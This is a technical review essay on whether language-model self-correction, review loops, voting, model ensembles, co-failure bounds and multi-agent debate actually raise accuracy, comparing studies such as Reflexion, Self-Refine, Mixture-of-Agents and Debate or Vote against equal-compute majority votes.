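When Reflexion was tested on HotpotQA, software compared the model's answer with the key after each attempt and told the model whether it had failed. Shinn and colleagues say the model corrected mistakes without access to the right answer, but this means only that it never saw the answer. One result could still be evidence for reflection. When the model simply retried the questions it had failed, it solved none of them, but with written notes it solved some. However, the test had only 100 questions, and because an answer had to match the key exactly, some of the gain may have come from rewording answers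 that were already right in substance.

A second flaw was a weak first prompt. In one Self-Refine task, the model has to write a text containing 20 to 30 given concepts. Review raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%, but the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt did. When Huang's group put fuller instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%. Adding the review loop lowered the score to 75.1% and used seven calls.

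Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't properly judge their own reasoning. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Their evidence that review lowers accuracy is less consistent. GPT-4 Turbo scored 91.5% on GSM8K with one run. After a round of review it scored 88.0%, 90.0% or 91.0%, depending on the wording of the review prompt. The sample had 200 questions, so the smallest drop is a single question. Some prompts seem to make a model change correct answers, while others leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

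Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and found the same two flaws in several well-known studies. They argue that a test of self-correction has to start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information. By this standard, they found no convincing success from prompting a model to criticise its own work, except on tasks unusually easy to check. Models could revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the main difficulty was producing it.

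### Review against sampling at equal cost

Even a loop that raises accuracy may do worse than a vote that uses the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested this on three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500.

The study compared seven methods:

- a single chain of thought, at temperature zero
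- Plan-and-Solve, a single run in which the model plans first
- Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and revision
- Reflexion, in which the model judges each attempt and retries up to three times if it says the attempt is wrong
- a forced version of Reflexion, which always retries three times
- best-of-eight, in which the model picks one of its own eight answers
- a debate among three copies of the model

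No method had access to the answer key. Mirzaei counted all the tokens each method generated, including critiques and notes, and compared its accuracy with that of a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. To measure the accuracy of votes of different sizes, Mirzaei sampled 16 answers per question and repeatedly took random subsets of them. The 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models used all seven methods and the largest used four, which makes 36 comparisons over the two benchmarks.

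No method reliably beat the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse than the vote after a correction for testing several methods on the same model and benchmark. Only two of those ten results remain reliable if the correction covers all 36 comparisons at once. Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best-of-eight, which all have the model inspect its own work, scored below the vote in all 18 of their comparisons.

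The scores of the two revision methods are more informative than the count:

| Model and benchmark | One run | Self-Refine | Vote at the same cost | Forced Reflexion | Vote at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 71.3% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 52.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
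| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 87.3% | 92.9% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 63.3% | 73.5% |

In five of the six rows, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as a single run at temperature zero with the same initial prompt. Three rounds of criticism either changed very few answers or spoiled as many as they corrected. Self-Refine did little damage, but it used about five times as many tokens as one run, and using those tokens for a vote would have raised accuracy by several points. Forced Reflexion did slightly worse than a single run in five of the six rows, so starting over with notes about a possible mistake seems to have spoiled some right answers.

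### Picking against counting

Best-of-eight allows a stricter test because the same eight answers can also be put to a vote, so the two methods differ only in how they choose the final answer.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
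| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Counting did better every time, although at 7 billion parameters the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The smallest model was biased toward the first answer in the list, picking it about three-quarters of the time.

The gap shrank mostly because larger models more often picked the most common answer. On GSM8K, the pick differed from the majority answer on 30 questions for the smallest model and 8 for the largest. When the two differed and exactly one was right, the 7-billion-parameter model's pick was right in only 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. That figure would have to exceed 50% for picking to be more accurate than majority voting.

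Mirzaei's result seems to conflict with that of Sunkaraneni and colleagues, whose selector beat the majority vote by a wide margin on mathematics. Their selector compared answers in pairs and wrote at length before deciding. Mirzaei's prompt showed the model all eight answers at once and told it to reply with only the number of the best one, so it couldn't work anything out first. The result is strong evidence against a quick, one-line check by a small model, but we can infer little from it about careful judging.

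### A loop that never started

On the smallest model, Reflexion never retried, because the model judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions. Those answers were wrong on more than a quarter of the GSM8K questions and over half of the MATH-500 questions. Reflexion still scored 74.0% on GSM8K, more than a vote using the same amount of compute, because it was effectively a single run with a short comment at the end. In the repair-and-spoil model, both c and d were zero.

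The 3-billion-parameter model retried on 23% of GSM8K questions and 69% of MATH-500 questions, and scored about 1.5 points below the vote on each. The 18 negative results come from a group of methods that Mirzaei chose after seeing the results. The group leaves out the original Reflexion, even though it also has the model judge its own answers. With Reflexion's four comparisons included, 20 of 22 are negative, and the loop never ran in the two exceptions.

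Madaan and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. When ChatGPT reviewed its solutions to mathematics problems, in 94% of cases its feedback was that everything looked good. A developer who looks only at the final score can't tell a loop like this from one that works, so Mirzaei recommends reporting how often the model revises.

### How far the result reaches

The study is careful but small. With 150 questions, it can usually detect only differences of five or six points, so it doesn't rule out modest benefits from some of the methods. It also ran each method that involves random sampling only once.

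A limit of 1,024 tokens per call may have favoured voting on MATH-500, because it cut off some long solutions before the answer and these counted as wrong. A vote can still return an answer when a few of its runs are cut off, but a method that relies on one final draft fails if that draft is unfinished. Among the questions that every method finished, the 7-billion-parameter model's own pick beat the equal-compute vote by 2.7 points, and Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points. The 2.7-point gain was statistically significant before any correction across models and benchmarks. These were probably the easier questions, so this analysis isn't clearly better than the original. Every GSM8K answer was readable, so those results don't have this problem, and Self-Refine was still reliably worse on the two larger models.

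The models are small and date from 2024, and the tasks are all mathematics. Mirzaei notes that these are also tasks where voting, the competing method, can be used. On an essay or a summary, a review loop would only have to do better than a weaker alternative, such as picking a draft at random.

### Where review helps

The results in *Self-Refine* fit this division between tasks. GPT-4 gained 0.2 points on mathematics, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The share of programs it made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. Evaluators preferred its revised conversational replies 74.6% of the time and the originals 25.4%. The paper reports this as a gain of 49.2 points, but the two figures are shares of the same comparisons, so both would have been about 50% if revision had made no difference.

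Madaan and colleagues also varied the feedback. When GPT-3.5 invented acronyms, it scored 41.6% without revision, 48.0% when it revised without feedback, 54.0% with generic feedback and 56.4% with specific feedback. The critique therefore helped more than extra drafts alone. Kamoi and colleagues point out that some of the first prompts in this study were weak, so the total gains are probably overstated, but weak prompts don't explain why better feedback led to better revisions.

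Review can also help when a model can check an answer piece by piece. One of Kamoi's examples is a request to name politicians born in New York. After listing ten names, a model can check where each person was born, which is easier than answering the original question. Checking whether a sentence contains five required words is easier still. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should ask which tasks benefit from self-correction, instead of whether it works in general.

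Revision without outside feedback sometimes produces large gains on reasoning tasks. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models and counted the wrong answers that revision corrected separately from the right answers it made wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K, even though revision made 19.1% of its right answers wrong. It follows that at most 63% of its first answers were right. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B got 72% of Mirzaei's GSM8K sample right in one run, so the first prompt may have been weak here too. Zhang also tested a rule for deciding from the first response whether to revise. It helped in some settings, but in others always revising or never revising did better.

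*RefineBench* (2025) tested revision in stronger models, scoring their answers against checklists of what a good answer should contain. When the 34 models had to find the faults themselves, even the best scored low, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.3 points and GPT-5 at 29.1. These are final scores, so they don't show how much revision improved the answers. Some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, did improve their answers to legal questions. Giving a model the checklist items it had missed helped substantially, which suggests that finding faults was still harder than fixing them for the leading models of 2025. Newer models may be better at it.

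### Training a model to correct itself

Kamoi and colleagues found that models could learn to correct themselves when trained on large sets of feedback and revisions, often more than 100,000 examples. In several of these studies, the feedback came from people or a stronger model. In those cases the ability comes partly from outside the model, although the trained model no longer needs that help when it runs. Some experiments also trained the reviser better than the model that wrote the first answer, which makes revision look more useful than it is.

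Reinforcement learning doesn't need written feedback if a program can score the answers. According to Kamoi's survey, OpenAI used it to train o1, its 2024 reasoning model, to try different strategies and recognise its own mistakes. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a wider group of methods that train a model to revise its answers, so that it needs no external feedback when people use it.

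This kind of training changes the weights, so it changes the distribution in the first premise of the argument for a ceiling. It raises single-run accuracy, and most people would call it an improvement in the model itself. It also leaves fewer wrong answers for an external loop to repair, because a reasoning model has already checked its answer before the loop starts. The model has already missed the remaining mistakes at least once.

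Training may also make a model a better judge of its own answers. Mirzaei cites a study in which a model trained to verify its own answers beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters. His own models, which did not have this training, roughly caught up with majority voting at that size. He concludes that the training is what makes self-verification worth the tokens it uses. That is plausible, but the two studies used different set-ups. A direct test would have the same model judge the same answers before and after training.

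## Combining different models

A pipeline can also combine several different models. This changes the first premise of the argument for a ceiling, because each model's weights fix a different distribution over answers. More runs of one model can't remove its bias, but a model trained on different data may not make the same mistakes, so a mixed pool can sometimes outvote those mistakes.

Whether a combination of models beats a single model depends on which single model you compare it with. Suppose models A, B and C answer ten questions, and models that get the same question wrong give the same wrong answer.

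| Questions | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | right | right | right |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Total right | 8 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

The vote beats the average member, which gets 6.7 questions right, but loses to the best member, A. Picking the right model for each question would get nine right. To get all ten, the combination would have to solve a question that every member gets wrong. Beating the average helps only if the developer doesn't know which member is best. Otherwise, the combination needs to beat that member.

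### The co-failure bound

The co-failure rate, β, is the share of problems that every model in the pool gets wrong. It limits the accuracy of any system that returns one of the models' answers. These systems include votes and judges that pick a candidate answer. They also include routers, which choose a model for each question before any model answers, and cascades, which run a cheap model first and switch to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain.

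Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the proof, which is short. If every member's answer to a problem is wrong, the answer that the system returns is wrong too. This happens on a share β of the problems, so

accuracy ≤ 1 − β

and a perfect selector reaches this limit. The most that such a system can add to the best member is therefore

(1 − β) − accuracy of the best member

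which is the share of problems that the best member gets wrong and some other member gets right. In the example, it is one question in ten.

Chen acknowledges that the limit comes from older research on combining classifiers. The limit is useful because a developer can estimate β from one set of graded answers before building anything. If even the largest possible gain wouldn't cover the extra cost, no router or voting scheme is worth trying. The estimate holds only for a given number of runs, though, because a second answer from each model can lower β but can't raise it.

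The bound doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading several drafts, because the proof assumes that the system returns a member's answer. Suppose one draft sets up the right equation but makes an algebra mistake, and another sets up the wrong equation. Both final answers are wrong, but a model that reads both drafts could redo the algebra in the first and get the right answer. This shows that such a system could exceed 1 − β, but not that it often does.

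### What 67 models could gain

Chen's study, a single-author preprint, covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only some of the tests used all 67. The mixed set in the table combines four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and school science on which leading models already score highly. MMLU-Pro is a harder set of multiple-choice questions.

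| Questions | Models | Best model | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set | 15 | 92.3% | 96.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15 | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

The routers captured almost none of the possible gain on the mixed set. The best of the three that Chen trained scored 90.6% on held-out questions, compared with 90.1% for the best single model, a difference that could be chance. The other two did worse than the best model. Chen also tried GPT-5-mini as a router, giving it a description of each model's strengths, but it sent every question to the best model and so gained nothing. One of Chen's tables lists a negative router result for MMLU-Pro, but Chen writes that all the router tests used the mixed set.

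Chen concludes that a question's wording is little help in predicting which model will get it right. That may be true, but the trained routers may also have had too little data, since the mixed set had only 480 questions.

The perfect-choice figures for multiple-choice tests are also less impressive than they look. If 52 models guessed at random among GPQA's four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question is about one in three million, so perfect choice would score 100% by luck alone. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the GPQA questions and had five language models grade the written answers, every tested model failed on 10 of them, a co-failure rate of 12.7%. Chen describes this as an effect of the answer format, and lucky guesses would explain much of it.

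MATH-500 requires written answers, so guessing matters less there. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 problems, a co-failure rate of 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). But the scores look too low, because the best of Chen's 67 models got 83.6%, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98% of MATH-500 right in a single run in Loo's test of voting. Chen graded the answers with a program, and had already replaced an earlier version that put one model's accuracy off by 26 points. Some of the 17 shared failures may therefore be grading errors, in which case the true ceiling is higher.

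### Why more voters stop helping

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, but the errors of different models aren't independent, partly because the models learn from similar data. The simplest way to describe this is a common-factor model, which gives each model i a hidden score on every question:

score = m + √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξᵢ

The model answers correctly if its score is above zero. U is a random number that all the models share on that question, so a low U makes the question harder for all of them. Each ξᵢ is a random number specific to model i. U and the ξᵢ all follow the standard normal distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is Φ. The correlation between two models' scores is ρ, and setting m = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) gives every model the error rate α.

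For a given U, each model is right with probability

Φ((m + √ρ U) / √(1 − ρ))

and the models' remaining errors are independent. A very large majority is then almost certainly right if this probability is above one half, which means that U is above −m/√ρ. The vote fails whenever U is lower, so its error rate can't fall below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, this gives:

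| Correlation ρ | Error rate of an unlimited vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 20% |

At a correlation of one half, an endless supply of models would remove less than half of the error. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for two-answer questions under this model of correlated errors, even the best possible rule for combining the answers can't bring the error below the floor. If ρ is below 1, the co-failure rate still goes to zero as the pool grows, so some model in a large enough pool is almost always right, but the answers alone don't show which one.

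Choosing models from different families lowers the correlation ρ. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on medical questions converted to yes-or-no form and found a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. They then built ensembles one model at a time, adding whichever gave the most new information about the answer. The five-model ensemble built this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for an ensemble of the five most accurate models. The best single model, GPT-5-chat, had an error rate of 16.9%, so the ensemble improved on it by only about 0.6 percentage points.

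### Joint failure is invisible in pairs

Researchers often summarise a pool by the average correlation between pairs of models, but that average can't determine the co-failure rate. Chen proves this for pools of three or more models, and an example with four questions is enough to show why.

| Question | Wrong in pool 1 | Wrong in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
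| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | none | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on exactly one, so every pairwise statistic is the same. But the first pool has a ceiling of 100% with perfect choice and scores only 25% with a majority vote, while the second pool scores 75% with either method.

On MATH-500, Chen fitted the common-factor model to the measured correlations, which averaged 0.78. It predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, and the observed rate was 5.2%. The gap was absent for pairs of models and grew with the size of the pool. Chen's explanation is that a share π of problems defeats every model, while errors on the rest are independent with some rate α₀. For m models this gives

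β = π + (1 − π) α₀^m

As the pool grows, the second term vanishes and π remains. In the common-factor model, by contrast, an additional language model always has some chance of succeeding. Chen's data fit this explanation, but they don't show why π is above zero. Every language model also fails a problem if the answer key is wrong or the grading program can't read the answer.

Turkmen and colleagues studied 12 language models and found that a version of the common-factor model with a separate correlation for each pair predicted well how many would fail together. This may not conflict with Chen's result, since Turkmen's pool was much smaller and the questions in that study had only two possible answers.

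### Votes that lose to the best member

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The models averaged 74.6% correct. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, nearly ten points higher, but four models scored higher still, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But each question had four options, so 15 random guesses would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group as a whole "knows" the answers.

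When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is better evidence of shared errors. A right answer can win without a majority if the wrong votes are split among several options, but here they mostly went to the same one. Unequal ability also hurt the vote, because the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, had as much weight as Gemini.

Chen also found that combining models without regard to their quality did worse than using the best one alone. Across all 455 possible trios from the 15-model pool, a majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the mixed set.

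Several models from one family can also dominate a vote. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images. Five of the models were versions of Qwen2.5-VL. On VQAv2, one of three benchmarks, the correlation between models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were worth about three independent voters, slightly more than the 2.2 that Kohli found in a panel of nine judges.

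A vote weighted by each model's accuracy scored 86.7% on VQAv2, barely above the best model's 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority outvoted it. Giving each model family a single vote recovered about a third of the score lost on those questions, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on a much larger group of easier ones. The two effects roughly cancel, according to the paper's breakdown.

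Training a program on the pattern of votes did help. Bugaud used questions with known answers to train a small program to score each candidate answer by how many models and model families supported it and how accurate those models were. On GQA, another of the benchmarks, this scorer reached 66.5%, compared with 64.3% for the best single model and 64.0% for the weighted vote. It needed no further model calls, but it did need graded examples, which a plain vote doesn't.

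### Mixing models or resampling the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known system that writes a new answer from several drafts. Models called proposers each answer the prompt independently. Each model in the next layer receives the prompt and all these answers, and is told to evaluate them critically and write one better reply. After one or more such layers, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final version.

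The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A GPT-4-based evaluator compares each reply with one by GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons won, adjusted for reply length. Six open models in three layers scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o and 51.3% for the best of the six alone. The aggregator also did better when it wrote a new reply than when it picked one of the drafts. But AlpacaEval measures which reply an evaluator prefers, so a reply that merges the best parts of six drafts could win more comparisons without solving anything that all six got wrong.

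In a two-layer version, six different proposers scored 61.3% and one model sampled six times scored 56.7%. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that diversity helps. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with the same six models and aggregator, but took all six drafts for the single-model version from the strongest proposer, WizardLM-2. That version scored 65.7% and the mixture scored 59.1%.

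Wang and colleagues had already tested each model as the proposer in the original paper, and WizardLM scored 63.8%, more than the mixture. The 56.7% matches their result for a weaker model, Qwen1.5-110B. The two papers therefore differ less in their data than in which single model they compare with the mixture.

Li and colleagues then used three smaller models, specialising in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures, each with six drafts. In the table, a general-purpose model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote the final answer for both the mixtures and the single-model version.

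| Benchmark | Best model, one run | Best of 13 mixtures | Six drafts by the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
| CRUX (reasoning about code) | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

On code and mathematics, every mixture scored below a single run of the specialist, partly because the aggregator was weak in those subjects. On MATH, the aggregator lowered the score even when all six drafts came from the specialist. When the specialist also wrote the final answer, the score was 69.8%, practically the same as for one run.

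The single-model version has an advantage because it uses the specialist suited to each benchmark. When Li and colleagues pooled the three benchmarks and used the model with the best overall average for all six drafts, the single-model version scored 59.7%. Two of the 13 mixtures scored higher, the better one by 0.35 points.

To explain the results, the group measured the quality of each set of drafts (their average accuracy) and their diversity (how much they differed) for over 70 combinations of models and temperatures. Both raised the final score, but a one-standard-deviation increase in quality added 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as the same increase in diversity, depending on the benchmark. Adding a different model therefore helps if it is about as good as the others. Adding drafts from an equally accurate Llama model to 30 drafts by Qwen2-7B raised the MMLU score by about 2 points, while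 adding drafts from a model 5 points weaker lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

Chen tested diversity among models of similar accuracy more directly. On MMLU-Pro, three different models from a group that scored between 74% and 86.5% beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average, and were ahead in all 60 ways of splitting the samples. The correlation between errors was 0.42 across models and 0.80 across samples of one model. On MATH-500 the advantage was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Another way of combining the answers also gave a smaller gain that wasn't statistically reliable.

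### Diverse teams with a judge

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the value of diversity depends on the selector. Let M be the average quality of a diverse team's answers, O the quality with perfect choice, and B the quality of the best single model. If a selector recovers a share s of the gap between M and O, the team beats the best model when

s > (B − M) / (O − M)

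In the Colombian law results, M = 74.6%, O = 98.4% and B = 90.5%, so a selector would have to recover 67% of the gap between M and O to match B, but the majority vote recovered 41%.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested three ways of combining answers on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to poetry. They used a diverse team of Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a uniform team of three runs of Opus. Three other models judged the final answer against a single Opus answer. The same three models also chose the final answer when the method required a judge to pick one. Because these models were partly judging their own choices, the researchers repeated the evaluation with two independent judges.

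| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse, judges pick | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Uniform, judges pick | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Diverse, members vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Diverse, one model writes a new answer | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The diverse team still won with independent judges, but its margin over an even split shrank by about two-thirds. All the comparisons were with Opus, and the group didn't test GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone. If the judges preferred one of those two to Opus, picking that model every time could have won as often. The experiment therefore shows only that the diverse team beat one of its members, which may not have been the best one.

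Selection can help on some tasks even when every candidate comes from the same model, though it didn't help the uniform team. In the software-repair experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, choosing among eight patches from the same small model raised the success rate by about nine points. Patches either pass the tests or fail them, so one model's runs can differ in ways that matter. On the open-ended tasks, the independent judges rated the uniform team's answer and the single Opus answer as tied in every comparison.

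Writing a new answer did poorly here but worked well in Mixture-of-Agents, and the choice of writer may explain some of the difference. Here, Claude Sonnet rewrote drafts by Opus and two other leading models. Wang and colleagues found that with the same six models writing drafts, the score ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model wrote the final reply. WizardLM, their best draft writer, scored only 52.9% when it wrote the final reply, so a model that writes good drafts isn't necessarily good at combining them.

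## Agents that debate and review one another

In a multi-agent system, language models read each other's work before a final answer is chosen. Voting doesn't allow this, because the models write their answers separately and cannot respond to each other's reasoning. An agent here is a language model with its own prompt and context, and several agents can share the same weights.

In a debate, every agent answers the same question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and answers again. The usual instruction is to use the other agents' solutions "as additional information", a prompt that *SVR-MAD* (2026) takes from earlier work by Du and colleagues. After a few rounds, the software usually takes a majority vote. In a role pipeline, one agent writes a draft, another reviews it and a third decides what to return.

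Agents that communicate could correct errors that a vote would not. If four agents make the same mistake in a calculation and the fifth points to the faulty line, a debate could reach the right answer where a vote would fail. An agent could also share a fact that only it has, for instance from a document the others didn't read. Both require agents to respond to what a message contains and not just to how many others agree with it.

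### Why debate may add nothing on average

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that voting produces most of the gains that people credit to debate. In their mathematical model, an agent's chance of being right is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

A simplified version has five agents, three with the right answer and two with the same wrong one. In the next round, each agent adopts the answer of one of the five at random, possibly its own. Each then has a 3/5 chance of being right, so the expected share of right agents stays at 60%. The actual share can change, with a 34% chance that four or five agents are right after the round and a 32% chance that two or fewer are. If four are right, the expected share after the following round is 80%, the same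 as the share before it.

Eventually all five agents agree, and the chance that they agree on the right answer is 60%. A vote before the debate would certainly have been right. Debate makes the answers more alike, which destroys the independence that voting relies on. The table shows this effect for five agents that each start with a 60% chance of being right on a question with two possible answers.

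| Rounds of random copying | Average agent | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 63.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 61.7% |
| In the limit | 60% | 60% |

In Choi and colleagues' model, agents keep some of their earlier opinion. Each agent holds a count for every possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for each time it read that answer. An agent with a count of three for the right answer and two for a wrong one is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers from agents with the same counts, three will be right on average, which would bring its count for the right answer to six out of ten. Four right answers would move it to 70% and two would move it to 50%, but the average over all possible outcomes is still 60%.

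The theorem assumes a fixed list of possible answers. It also assumes that each agent is as likely to be right as the agents it reads are on average, which is true when identical agents all read each other. Its most important assumption is that every answer counts equally, however good the reasoning behind it. This excludes the influence of better reasoning, which is the main thing debate is supposed to add. The theorem therefore shows that debate is useless on average if agents only count answers, but experiments are needed to tell whether real models do that.

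*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing has no fixed list of answers, so the theorem doesn't apply and debate might improve quality. When Choi's group tried debate on news summaries, a word-overlap score hardly changed over three rounds.

### What debate scored against a vote

Choi and colleagues ran five agents on seven benchmarks and compared three kinds of debate with a vote on the agents' initial answers.

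| Model | One run | Best debate | Vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The best debate for each model had two rounds of revision, so it used 15 answers per question, while the vote used five. Longer debates scored lower on average. Much of the vote's lead over the best debates comes from a set of arithmetic problems, on which Qwen scored 99% with the vote and 76% with its best debate. Without that set, Qwen's debate and vote scores are nearly the same, at 73.4% and 73.2%, and Llama's vote leads its debate by 2.3 points.

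The arithmetic results also don't fit the theorem. After five rounds in which all agents read each other's answers, Qwen scored 67%, below the 81% of a single run. Since the right answer was the most common one at the start for nearly every question, agents must have abandoned right answers more often than they adopted them.

The group then changed the debate rules to favour right answers. When agents kept their first correct answer for the rest of the debate, the average for Qwen rose to as much as 83.6%. This method needs the answer key, a flaw it shares with the early experiments on self-correction. A usable version lets an agent keep its answer if it matches the majority. This raised the score of a two-round debate by about three points to 76.3%, slightly below the plain vote.

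### Giving some answers more weight

A debate can improve on average if right answers influence the other agents more than wrong ones do. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*, try to identify right answers from what agents expect of each other. In each round, an agent privately gives a probability for every answer and predicts the average of the other agents' probabilities. If the prediction is q and the actual average is Q, the agent's score is

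S = 1 − ‖q − Q‖²

and the software multiplies the agent's weight by exp(ηS), where η controls how much the scores matter. The final vote uses the squares of the weights. The idea is that agents who fall for a common mistake expect everyone to agree with them, while an agent who sees through the mistake can predict that the others will make it.

Suppose four agents put all their probability on answer D and predict that every other agent will do the same, while a fifth puts all its probability on C and predicts that the others will choose D. The fifth agent's prediction is exactly right, so it scores 1. Each of the other four has one peer in four that chose C, so its prediction is off by 0.25 for both C and D, and it scores 1 − (0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.875. If η = 2 and no agent changes its answer or prediction, after three rounds the fifth agent's squared weight is about 4.5 times that of each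 other agent, which is enough to outvote all four together.

The calculation is the same if D is right. A wrong agent that correctly predicts its answer will be unpopular gets the same advantage, so the method could give wrong answers to questions that a vote gets right. The proof that the method moves towards the truth assumes that the agent with the right answer is the one that can predict the others' error.

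The experiments don't test this risk properly, because Liu and colleagues chose questions that a single agent consistently failed. There are few right answers to spoil on such questions, so almost any method that changes answers will look good. Using GPT-4o-mini, a vote scored 19.0%, the best ordinary debate 29.6% and the new method 43.2% with three rounds. (The paper gives 49.9% for the new method, but its six benchmark scores average 43.2%.) The results also depended heavily on the number of rounds. With the much larger Qwen3-235B, accuracy on medical questions was 69.7% with two rounds and 27.1% with three.

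In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) weighted answers by stated confidence. They proved that the expected share of correct answers rises if confident answers are more often correct. Language models tend to be overconfident, so they used reinforcement learning to train two small models to report their confidence accurately and to take other agents' confidence into account. They also sampled ten answers for each debate and chose a varied set of five to start from.

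With all these changes, debate scored 0.2 to 6.2 points higher than a vote on the six main benchmarks. But the vote used five answers from an untrained model, while the debate used at least 25 from a trained one. The largest gain was on GPQA with Llama 3.1 8B, from 29.0% to 35.2%. A version trained to pick the best answer without confidence scores reached 35.0%, so training, the varied start and the extra computation explain nearly all of that gain.

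*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another way to avoid giving every agent equal influence. One leader keeps control of the answer, and the other agents only send it criticisms.

### Following the majority

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, studied how models respond to the number of peers who disagree with them. A model answered a multiple-choice question, was told how many peers had chosen a different answer, and answered again without seeing the peers' arguments.

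A pipeline would benefit from a filter that blocks harmful revisions and keeps useful ones. A revision is harmful exactly when the original answer was right, so the filter has to detect whether that answer was right. Hu measured how well signals such as the model's confidence or its internal activity indicate this, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across six model families, the best signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A confidence filter that blocked about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the useful ones.

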